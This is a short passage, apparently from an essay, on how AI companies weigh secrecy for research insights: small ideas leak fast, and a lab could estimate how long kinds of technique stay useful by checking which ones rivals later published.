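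This approach works well for complex procedures and large collections of records, which are hard to leak in full before the first review. It works less well for ideas that fit into a few lines of code, which can leak in the first week, when researchers most need to discuss them and have the least evidence of their value. A company can keep the early group small, but that excludes colleagues who might have spotted a flaw or seen another use for the idea.

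Companies can also predict how long a type of insight will last more reliably than they can for an individual insight. A setting tuned to one model will probably expire sooner than the method for tuning it, and a scaffold that works around a model's weakness will probably expire when the weakness is fixed. Public evidence supports these rough rules, though a closed laboratory could check them against its own history. It could count how many of the techniques it classified three years ago are still in use and how many its rivals have since published, which would give it an actual value for s.
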